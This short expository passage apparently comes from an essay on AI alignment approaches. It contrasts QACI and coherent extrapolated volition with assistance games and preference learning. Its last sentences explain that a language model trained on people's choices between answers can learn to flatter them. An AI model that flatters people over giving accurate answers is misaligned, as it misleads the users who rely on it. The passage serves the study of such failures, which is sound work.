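Developers can't train a system on the exact score of either QACI or coherent extrapolated volition, because they can't calculate it for even one action. Orthogonal wants a new kind of AI that takes a formal goal as its input, and building one is a separate unsolved problem. Assistance games are much closer to current practice. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour already work on many well-defined tasks, and developers train language models on people's choices between answers. These methods usually assume that people's errors are random. If people regularly prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, the model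 will learn that they value flattery.
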